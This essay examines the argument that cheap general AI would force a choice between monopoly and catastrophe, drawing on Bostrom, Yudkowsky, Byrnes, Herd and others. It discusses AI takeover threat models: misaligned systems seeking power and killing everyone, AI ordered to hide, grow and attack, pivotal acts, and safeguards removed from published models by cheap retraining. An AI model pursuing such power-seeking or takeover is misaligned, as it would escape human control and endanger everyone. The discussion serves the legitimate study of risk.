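# Whether cheaply trainable general AI forces a choice between monopoly and catastrophe

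## The argument and the ideas it rests on

General AI is artificial intelligence that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, including long projects without human help. Some researchers expect that once somebody finds the right method, even small groups will be able to afford to train such a system. Several writers argue that the world would then have to choose between a monopoly on general AI and a catastrophe. They reason that if thousands of people can build general AI, some will build dangerous versions. If nobody can defend against those, someone has to stop people from building them, and only an actor strong enough to overpower every rival could do that.

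The argument grew out of a 2019 academic paper and later essays, most of them on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. It is modeled on an older worry about nuclear weapons, so a reader can follow most of its steps without knowing how AI works, though some terms need explaining first.

### General AI, training compute and misalignment

Most of the literature uses the term "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an essay answering a question from the philosopher David Chalmers, describes general intelligence as whatever allows human brains to do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected our ancestors for that skill. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) emphasizes independence and the ability to work things out, rather than a stock of knowledge. His example is writing a business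 plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion than general AI. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) uses the word for a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human. Writers on this subject easily shift from one notion to the other, but the claim about cheap training concerns general AI, while the claims about unstoppable attacks and overwhelming power usually assume something well beyond human ability. Byrnes expects AI to go from unimpressive prototypes to superintelligence in two years at most. Anyone who expects a long period of roughly human-level systems has reason to be more suspicious of the argument's later steps.

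Developers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They run a learning procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, again and again, until the system's outputs score well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a figure that Byrnes cites from the research group Epoch. Compute serves as a rough measure of cost, since chips and electricity cost money, and also of visibility, since a government can find a giant data centre more easily than a few machines in an office. "Cheaply trainable" means within the budget of small groups, from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars, once the method is known. The last condition carries a lot of weight. Finding the method might take decades and billions of dollars, and copying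 it might still be cheap. (Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough.)

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. This can happen because training rewards results, and several different goals may produce the same good results during training but lead to different behavior in new circumstances. The argument that misalignment could be deadly also depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, holds more resources and has fewer opponents. *An artificially structured argument* reasons that a system with no concern for human survival would therefore have a reason to kill everyone if it ever found a reliable way that took few resources.

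Alignment in this sense does not protect against misuse, because a system that perfectly obeys someone who wants to commit a massacre is aligned but still dangerous. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that experts who find rogue AI implausible have been wrong to dismiss the whole danger for that reason, since superintelligence would also give people raw power and make other dangerous technologies easier to create.

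### Six premises and two conclusions

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

- P1. General AI becomes cheap to train.
- P2. Many actors then build it, and some of the systems are misaligned or serve people who want to do mass harm.
- P3. Defence cannot keep pace with such systems, so safety requires preventing people from building them.
- P4. Only an actor with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all rivals, can prevent it.
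- P5. Some actor can gain that advantage in time and can enforce the ban.
- P6. A monopoly on general AI is a lesser evil than the catastrophe.

If P1 to P3 are true, a world in which anyone may build general AI ends badly. P4 rules out every form of restraint except a monopoly, and P5 is the claim that a monopoly is achievable. Together, the five premises imply a dilemma in which there will be either a monopoly or a catastrophe. This conclusion is not a recommendation, because a person could accept all five premises and still think that permanent rule by one AI company would be worse than risking extinction.

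People often conflate this dilemma with the practical conclusion that someone ought to seize control. That conclusion also requires P6. Even P6 may not be enough, because it compares two final outcomes, while an actor must decide whether to try to seize control, and the attempt could fail or start a war.

P5 is false if nobody can get far enough ahead in time or nobody can keep the ban in force. If P1 to P4 are still true in that case, only the catastrophe remains. Showing that a monopoly is infeasible is therefore not reassuring by itself. Reassurance requires one of the first four premises to be false. P1 would be false if only a few visible firms could afford general AI, P2 if all the builders were careful and well-meaning, P3 if defenders could keep up with attackers, and P4 if rivals restrained each other by agreement.

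If, for illustration, each of the first five premises has an 80 per cent probability given that the earlier ones hold, then all five are true with a probability of about 33 per cent. That is the chance that the world faces the dilemma. There is a further 8 per cent chance that P1 to P4 hold and P5 fails, in which case catastrophe is the only outcome. In the other 59 per cent, at least one of the first four premises is false, and some other way out may exist. A person can therefore find each premise quite plausible and think the forced choice less likely than not, yet still have good reason to worry. *An artificially structured argument* contains a similar warning about its own premises. It says that people who expect ruin from AI mostly reached that view by weighing many pieces of evidence, and that the deductive form is a convenience for discussion.

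### Easy nukes

The argument descends from a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019). In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass in the right arrangement were enough for a nuclear explosion.

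Szilard sees that he must keep his discovery secret, and he first thinks of persuading the few colleagues who might hit on the same idea to stop publishing. Most will keep publishing unless he tells them why they should stop, but telling them spreads the secret. Meanwhile, physics advances until an inventive student can make a discovery that once took a genius.

So he turns to Albert Einstein, as he did in fact, and the two of them alert President Roosevelt. Suppose the government then overcomes long legal and political odds and bans nuclear physics outside secure facilities. It cannot explain the ban without giving away the secret. University departments close, and the dismissed physicists wonder what the danger could be. Some work it out, and some of those tell their friends, or publish because they object to the ban. Spies carry the idea abroad, where other scientists would have found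 it anyway.

Once the knowledge is out, the government can only go after the materials. Civilisation cannot do without metal, so that leaves glass and batteries. The police can confiscate window panes and batteries, but shards of glass lie about everywhere and people hide what they have. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities. The survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, with informers, raids on private homes and execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together. Even then people remember the bomb, and the danger returns as soon as they relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

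In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. Treaties are part of the reason, but they relied on the scarcity of fissile material, which was a matter of luck.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises the story by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white and some grey. None has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

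That condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do something that almost everybody condemns. Second, global governance is limited, with no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives are diverse. Many actors follow their own perceived interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

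Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants to know when the damage becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and damage short of extinction can be enough. Most writers on AI have extinction in mind. The difference matters for P6, because the worse the catastrophe, the more harms count as lesser evils.

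Easy nukes illustrate a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use for this vulnerability to exist. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky, low-yield bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a germ that kills billions after a year of work, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because one successful release would be enough to destroy it.

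The risk depends heavily on the number of actors. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of doing the fatal thing, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance is about half a per cent with five actors and above 99.99 per cent with ten thousand. P1, a claim about prices, matters so much to an argument about survival because the price of training affects how many actors there are. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which in a population of eight billion would come to more than eight thousand people. He also estimates that halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or a thousand, and halving the number of attackers prevents it only in the narrow range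 of cases where the full number would have been enough and half is not.

A second category, Type-2a, covers cases in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first survives largely unharmed. Ordinary motives, such as fear of the other side, are enough to cause disaster in such cases.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he thinks giving up technology or changing people's motives would offer little general protection. The options he sees remaining are much stronger policing, through near-total surveillance, and much stronger global governance. He counts this as a reason for both, but does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

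Getting from the hypothesis to P4 requires a further premise. Bostrom's paper supports the claim that somebody must be able to stop dangerous building everywhere, but it does not show that only a decisive advantage could provide that ability. Under the hypothesis, the necessary governance could come from one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency, or equally from strong multilateral institutions.

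### Where general AI fits the analogy, and where it does not

The closest equivalent in AI to glass and batteries is the GPU, the type of chip on which most AI systems train. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, observes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He argues that weaker and weaker actors, with a shrinking share of the world's computing power, will therefore become able to build general AI. In his view, if all the big companies held back, that would only delay this unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Byrnes describes a situation even closer to glass and batteries. He thinks the dangerous research consists of people experimenting with small models and posting the results publicly, which a government could hardly forbid. Once the method is known, he expects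 tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train superintelligence.

General AI also differs from a glass-and-metal bomb in ways that make matters worse. Someone has to set off the bomb, but a misaligned system could kill people even if its builder wanted only profit or fame. The people who could cause a disaster therefore include everyone careless enough to run such a system, a group surely larger than the apocalyptic residual. In a note, Bostrom classes the race to superintelligence as Type-2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. The formula above needs care here because it assumes independent actors, whereas developers who use the same published method will tend to succeed or fail together. If the method is unsafe, a handful of them may be enough for disaster.

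General AI would also be enormously useful. People would want it for medicine, science and money, whereas nobody in Bostrom's story wants a home-made bomb for a good purpose. Nielsen argues that the benefits and threats come from the same understanding. A researcher who designs viruses for gene therapy has to learn how a virus evades the immune system, and that knowledge is just as useful for designing a virus that causes a pandemic. People would therefore lose far more from a ban on general AI than from a ban on bombs, and people with ordinary motives would try to get round it.

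General AI also differs from Bostrom's bombs in two ways that offer some hope. First, one bomb cannot protect a city from another, but general AI could look for weaknesses in software, watch for new diseases and design countermeasures. Nielsen speaks of a "supply of safety" and compares it with fire safety. Societies secure the surroundings, with building codes, materials and alarms, rather than trying to make matches safe, and as of 2014 the United States was spending more than 300 billion dollars a year on this. He is not at all sure that this approach will work for superintelligence, since new threats could appear as fast as technology advances, while defences often have to wait for institutions to act. Second, Bostrom could stipulate that his bombs had no remedy, whereas for general AI P3 is a claim about the world that has to be argued for.

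The last difference is that an early general AI might greatly help the first mover find and stop other AI projects, whereas an early bomb in the easy-nukes story would not have helped the American government find everybody else's glass. The first mover may also have time to use its AI this way, if general AI is expensive at first and becomes cheap later. P5 depends on both possibilities and has no counterpart in Bostrom's example.

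### How the AI version came together

Bostrom mentioned AI as a possible black ball only in passing. Three years later, Yudkowsky brought most of the parts of the argument together in *AGI Ruin*. He supposes that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Building one harmless system does not help, because someone else soon builds a harmful one. He argues that while only one or a few actors have general AI, they must use it to do something drastic enough to prevent that. He adds that no mild act would be enough, because any act that would stop all other projects requires an AI powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

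In most of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that people are not on course to align a system capable of seizing power, and that failure on the first serious try is fatal. Readers sometimes take the essay as a plea for seizing power. He holds something like P1 to P4 and expects P5 to fail, at least on the present path, which leaves catastrophe as the only outcome.

Later writers tested or changed individual steps of the argument. Another 2022 essay by Byrnes, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, asks how well society could withstand sudden and ruthless attacks by misaligned systems, such as one that sets off a nuclear exchange. Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that the pre-emptive act Yudkowsky considers necessary is needed if conflict between powerful AI systems has certain properties, such as an advantage for the attacker and a low cost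 of attack, and is much less necessary if it lacks them. Tyre uses Bostrom's example of the bomb to explain why cost matters, since the world can limit the number of nuclear powers because the weapons are expensive and conspicuous to make. He thinks AI conflict probably does have the properties that make a pre-emptive act necessary.

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) removes misalignment from the argument by assuming that the first general AIs faithfully follow human orders. The systems spread, and more and more people own one that can improve itself. Each owner can order the AI to hide, grow stronger and attack. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins and is likely to be among the worst of the players. His version shows that P2 can hold even if the technical problem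 of alignment is completely solved.

A reader of Herd's essay raised a good objection. Herd had said both that the first attacker would probably win and that stopping all other projects would be very difficult. But if a first strike can defeat everyone, it can also stop everyone from building, so the two claims are in tension. Herd replied that stopping the other projects may be possible but still risky and bloody, so decent people may put it off until somebody worse goes ahead. More generally, evidence that attack beats defence supports P3 and tends to support P5 as well.

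Byrnes's 2025 essay gives the strongest version of P1. In a footnote, he also states the dilemma as a choice between a vulnerable world with many AIs and a world with one AI that can crush the rest. He calls both bad and doesn't favor either.

### Decisive advantage, pivotal act and singleton

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could overcome all its rivals, whether or not it ever does. Byrnes applies the term to AI systems and includes the power to co-opt competitors as well as to crush them.

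A pivotal act is one use of that position. It is a single large action, taken with powerful AI, that stops others from building AI that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky's standard example is "burn all GPUs", which he does not propose but offers as a slight overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take. He chose an example he could disown because he believes every act that would work lies outside what people are willing to discuss. One act may not be enough, because factories could make new GPUs. Unless the damage were permanent, someone would have to keep preventing their production, so P5 requires enforcement as well as a lead.

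In this argument, monopoly means continuing, exclusive control over who may build general AI. This is narrower than a singleton, a term that *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain. A monopolist of general AI might leave taxes, borders and elections alone, but it is unclear whether it could do so and still enforce its ban on a reluctant great power.

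A decisive advantage does not have to end in a singleton. Byrnes imagines an AI that breaks into every data centre on Earth, secures the machines or destroys the chips, sets up defences against later systems, and then deletes itself. It would hold absolute power only temporarily. He points out that even in this benign scenario, the whole future would at some point depend on one system working as intended.

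Four kinds of actor could hold the monopoly. The simplest is the company that builds general AI first. Herd expects the people who run such companies to like power and to prefer their own values to humanity's, which is one reason he expects the first systems to follow orders. He thinks a state is more likely than a company to attempt a pivotal act, and more likely to start a nuclear war by trying. A coalition could also hold the monopoly. Tyre allows for a group of states behind the act, and Herd places some hope in a joint act if the owners of general AI are few and have similar values. Such a coalition satisfies P4 because its members can together overpower everyone outside it, whereas a treaty among rivals that held even though nobody could impose it would be a counterexample.

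The fourth possible holder is an AI system. Byrnes considers AIs with good motives that do what they think best rather than always following human instructions, and AIs that gather power and then hand it over to a person or an institution. But a misaligned system with a decisive advantage would stop rival projects just as thoroughly to protect itself, and it might then kill everyone, which would make the outcome both a monopoly and a catastrophe. P6 can therefore only be about monopolies held by people or by an AI that shares enough of their aims, and anyone who relies on P5 has to explain how the winner of the race would come to be one of these.

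## How cheap general AI would have to be

P1 is a claim about price, and people pay for a general AI when they invent the method, when they use it to train a system, and when they copy a trained system and adapt it to their own purposes. A trained system can be copied because it is a file of numbers, called its weights. The prices of these three steps can differ greatly. Today's language models took decades of research to invent, and training a leading one costs tens of millions of dollars or more, but copying one only requires downloading its weights.

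P1 has to be about the price of training once the method is known, though inventing the method may be expensive. Cheap copying would not be enough, because it gives many people general AI only if a developer publishes the weights or fails to protect them from theft. A few firms with good security and a common policy could prevent both without overpowering anybody. But if training from scratch is cheap, anyone who learns the method can make a new system, no matter how well the firms guard their own. To prevent that, the firms would have to keep the method secret, and in Bostrom's story Szilard finds out how hard it is to keep an idea secret.

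P2 could still hold at a higher price than the few hundred thousand dollars that P1 allows. If fifty organisations could afford to build general AI, and each independently had a one in twenty chance of making a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one fatal mistake would be about 92 per cent. Far more than fifty companies and governments could pay for a training run the size of GPT-4's. But a run of that size would occupy 5,000 modern chips for almost four months, which is hard to hide. A lower price would therefore increase the number of builders and make them harder to detect.

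### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's case for a very low price starts from the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and runs across some 100 million similar units. Even if that description is wrong, the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small amount of genetic code, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has found yet. He repeated the premise in December 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, adding that someone will eventually reverse-engineer the algorithm or reinvent something like it.

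One objection is that someone would already have found such a method, since there is so much money to be made. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points out that researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

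The brain shows that a powerful learning method exists, but not how many operations a computer would need to do the same job. Byrnes's figure of one gaming graphics card is a guess. He says it rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. He argues that we shouldn't extrapolate from GPT-4, because different learning algorithms turn compute into performance at different rates. A 2020 study of language models found separate performance curves for transformers, the network design behind today's models, and for the older LSTM design. A third design could have a third curve, in which case we could infer little about its cost from GPT-4's.

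### What the estimates come to in chips and dollars

Byrnes also states his guess as a ratio. He thinks the next kind of AI will need 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common type of data-centre chip, rather than a gaming card. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical peak, ten of them would finish the job in 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

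A comment under the essay gives a higher figure, roughly estimating that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. Spread over thirty years, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a brain would perform slightly fewer operations per second than one H100. The table compares the two guesses with GPT-4. It uses a rental price of three dollars per chip-hour, which follows from a figure in Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts the cost of three hours on eight H100s at $73.

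| Training run | Operations | Time on ten H100s | Rent at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 158 years | $42 million |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 2.4 years | $625,000 |
| Byrnes's thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 58 days | $42,000 |

P1 holds comfortably with the thousandth but is borderline with the lifetime figure. By the comment's estimate, a run using a lifetime's worth of compute would cost about $200,000 in 2025 and around $30,000 within five years. The 2025 price implies cheaper or faster chips than the table assumes. If the price falls as predicted, small groups could afford such a run by about 2030.

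Byrnes's two guesses are not quite consistent. Byrnes says that training on a single card might take "many months", but a good gaming card does perhaps a fifth of the useful work of an H100 and would need about eight years for 2 × 10²² operations. To finish within a year, the method would have to use about 8,000 times less compute than GPT-4, rather than 1,000 times less. The difference matters little for P1, since renting ten chips for 58 days is already cheap, but it shows how rough the estimates are.

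Another reader asked why the comparison should be with a single lifetime, when evolution had searched extensively before any human was born and so had access to far more data. The commenter who had estimated the cost of the lifetime run agreed that the evolutionary figure deserves some weight, though less, because evolution seems so inefficient. A different commenter argued that counting operations overstates a graphics card's power relative to a brain, because brains have huge numbers of long-range connections and much of a large AI system's work is moving data rather than multiplying. This commenter doubted that anyone with a GPU or two could do anything dangerous, even with a new method. The objection is reasonable, but its numbers came from a chatbot and the commenter had not checked them.

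So the brain's existence establishes P1 only if ordinary chips can imitate the brain's learning without losing much efficiency, and nobody will know whether they can until somebody understands how the brain learns.

### Would a large cluster get there first?

Besides compute, a group needs people who can make the training method work. Byrnes expects this requirement to be small too. He guesses that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new kind of AI's first impressive results to superintelligence. Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. If he is right, neither chips nor expertise would keep the number of capable actors below the tens of thousands he predicts.

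The estimate leaves out the effort of reaching that first impressive result, which Byrnes thinks is most of the work. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, and he compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but taking it far beyond any human then requires little further research. Developers could add more neurons, run the system faster or make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could search some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

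Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the main reply in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that before anyone has the complete method, someone will have a worse version, perhaps one that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. People with big data centres can use this version, and they can make it useful earlier by combining it with language models and training it on human examples. Greenblatt therefore expects that someone with a large cluster will have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

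He also draws a different lesson from AlphaZero. By his estimate, going from a skilled Go player to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more compute, which he calls small in some ways and "not that small" in others. In practice he expects slower returns around the level of top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the full improvement he describes, about 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. A project with ten chips could not simply rent that much, though the owner of a giant data centre might have enough for a good part of the improvement.

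Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which must be useful by itself, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements. A team that had found only some of, say, twenty improvements might already have a general AI that is very expensive to run, or one no better than an unskilled worker. Byrnes answered that a half-finished brain-like system would still do nothing that language models cannot do, so nobody would be impressed until it was almost complete. A third reader compared this to copying a modern steam engine part by part. People developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a copy may do nothing until the last part is in place.

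I think neither side has won the exchange on the evidence so far, because both are reasoning about an algorithm that nobody has seen.

 Greenblatt's view does have the more common pattern on its side, as Byrnes concedes when he calls sudden breakthroughs rare.

If Greenblatt is right, P1 may still come true, but later. For a year or more, only the owners of large clusters would have general AI. That interval would give defenders time to prepare. It would also give a first mover time to act, which makes P5 easier to believe. If Byrnes is right, the interval lasts only as long as the first group keeps its method secret, so the strongest version of P1 makes P5 harder to believe.

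### Falling prices for the methods of today

P1 could also come true without a brain-like method. Language models might become general AI at great expense and then become cheaper to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability.

An often-cited estimate is that this efficiency grew 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. Those innovations together explained less than a factor of 10, and innovations from their survey of other work explained less than another factor of 10. According to MIT FutureTech's summary of the research,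 *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the rest came from innovations that save more compute the larger the training run is, such as the move from LSTMs to transformers.

This counts against P1, because an improvement that helps mainly in giant training runs does little for a small group with ten chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats the finding as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much progress is still to come.

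The price of old capabilities has still fallen. Training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cost about $43,000. Seven years later, Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold reduction. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that 6-fold might come from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. He offers the split as a plausibility check and did not measure it.

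Byrnes also reasons that if the core learning algorithm has improved less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, then researchers seem to get close to the best version of an idea quickly. They might do the same with a new kind of AI, which would shorten Greenblatt's interval. Byrnes does not think the analogy is very strong evidence.

Some estimates of the rate of catch-up are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls. Its overall forecast for the coming year is a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold. A commenter on the post objected that a few models drive the result, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. Almost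 any developer could match those models with less compute.

Suppose the first general AI costs a billion dollars to train, and P1 becomes true when the price reaches $100,000, a 10,000-fold drop. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, an Epoch AI estimate that Byrnes disputes, this takes about nine years. If the requirement falls 20-fold a year, it takes about three. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods, and innovations that work only at large scale would lengthen them.

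Some of the catching up is also closer to copying than to independent training. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Byrnes thinks this explains most of the fall in the cost of running models of a given quality. A latecomer who relies on distillation needs a leader who sells access to its model or makes it public. If the leader kept its general AI private, the cost for everyone else would probably fall more slowly.

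More efficient training also helps the leaders. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) describe two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More actors can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each actor can reach a higher level with the compute it already has (the performance effect). Large investors can therefore stay ahead while older capabilities spread. The access effect is the important one for P2, because a system that can cause a catastrophe can still do so after somebody else builds a better one. P3 covers whether the better system could protect people from it.

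### Copies that anyone can download

Cheap training is still a forecast, but people can already copy some trained models cheaply. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published those of DeepSeek-V3, so people can download both models without paying for their training.

If general AI turns out to be a language model and some developer publishes its weights, many actors will have it, whatever it costs to train. They could remove its safeguards with further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. P2's "many actors" would be true even if P1 were still false.

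But this route depends on a few organisations continuing to give away expensive models. They might stop for commercial reasons or because their governments tell them to, and the data centres they need are easy to find. A published model cannot be recalled, so they would have to stop before the first dangerous release. Getting them to stop would still be a far smaller task than policing everyone who owns ten chips, which leaves much more room for doubt about P4.

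### Whether language models have a ceiling

The weight Byrnes's cheap method deserves depends partly on whether anyone will need it. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote that imitating human text makes a model powerful quickly but has "a natural ceiling (i.e., existing human knowledge)". He also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that a discovery can take a long time despite a large reward. He suggested that its proof might turn out to be simple, and that the brain's algorithm might too.

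In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026). A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026). The start-up Physical Superintelligence had also used AI to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008, according to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*.

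Byrnes's claim that language models are limited to existing human knowledge is therefore wrong as he stated it. He had already argued for a narrower view in July 2026, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. Developers now add a second stage of training, in which a model attempts problems that a computer can check and the training reinforces whatever worked. Byrnes estimated that even if this stage used half the compute, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information the model takes in. He accepted that a little information can matter a lot, for instance by raising a model's success rate on a task from 0.1 to 90 per cent. But he expected language models to do best where they have both human work to imitate and answers that a computer can check.

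Mathematics has both. Alpöge also gave Claude a good deal of direction. By his account, he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogy. Near the end, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument is derived from an older one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. These facts fit the narrower view.

Another of Byrnes's remarks has held up less well. In the discussion under his July essay, he said that mathematicians who study AI results learn something new only as one learns a stranger's name, because they already have the background or can get it from textbooks. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill 60,000 pages and that mathematicians cannot yet follow it. The proof may be less difficult than its length suggests, since Alpöge made it long partly as a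 joke and expects most of it to be unnecessary.

The remaining part of Byrnes's claim is that humans can keep figuring things out over long periods, building new concepts on other new concepts, in a way that language models never will. He states this opinion without arguing for it. A proof reached in a few weeks of guided work does not refute it, but people who expected language models to stall well before this point have less reason to trust their estimates of the limit. *My research agenda and work* is based on the opposite bet, that developers will reach dangerous AI by adding continuous learning and better self-management to language models, though it allows that Byrnes's scenario could happen first.

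The proof is evidence both for and against P1. If language models can become general AI, it will probably be very expensive at first, and the price will take years to come down. But AI that can do original mathematics may also find a cheaper way to learn. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including the improvement of AI itself. The compute that a learning method needs is easy to test. Byrnes had considered that language models might discover the new method and said he was not sure he cared, since the world afterwards would be just as dangerous. But it matters who runs the search, because a company that found the method with its own AI would already own a large cluster, and small groups could build general AI cheaply only once the method leaked or they found it themselves.

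## What it means for defence to fall behind

Cheap training would let many people build general AI. That leads to catastrophe only if some of them do great harm with it, on purpose or by accident (the second half of P2), and everyone else, who would also have general AI, cannot stop them (P3).

### Who would do harm

Some people want mass death and will work for it. Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained in science and technology. Its leaders first predicted an apocalypse and later tried to cause one. They made chemical and biological weapons and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Aum had the will and the materials, so it probably lacked the skill, which general AI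 would supply.

AI companies train their models to refuse such people, but this protection is cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars further training a published language model, which made it far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent. Nielsen expects armed forces and many companies to build versions without safeguards, since gene therapists and military laboratories both have uses for a model that knows about human viruses. If P1 is true, a malicious group could train its own system without safeguards instead of removing them from an existing one.

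Developers can also cause harm without malice. Suppose the first careful developer offers its safe design to every newcomer. In the discussion under *AGI Ruin* in 2022, Byrnes asked what happens if the next three developers accept the design, but the twelfth has its own ideas and throws it away. As the number of developers grows, the chance that at least one refuses approaches certainty. With thousands of developers, it is hard to deny that some will be malicious or careless, but it is difficult to know how much damage they could do before somebody stopped them.

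### The balance and the single weak point

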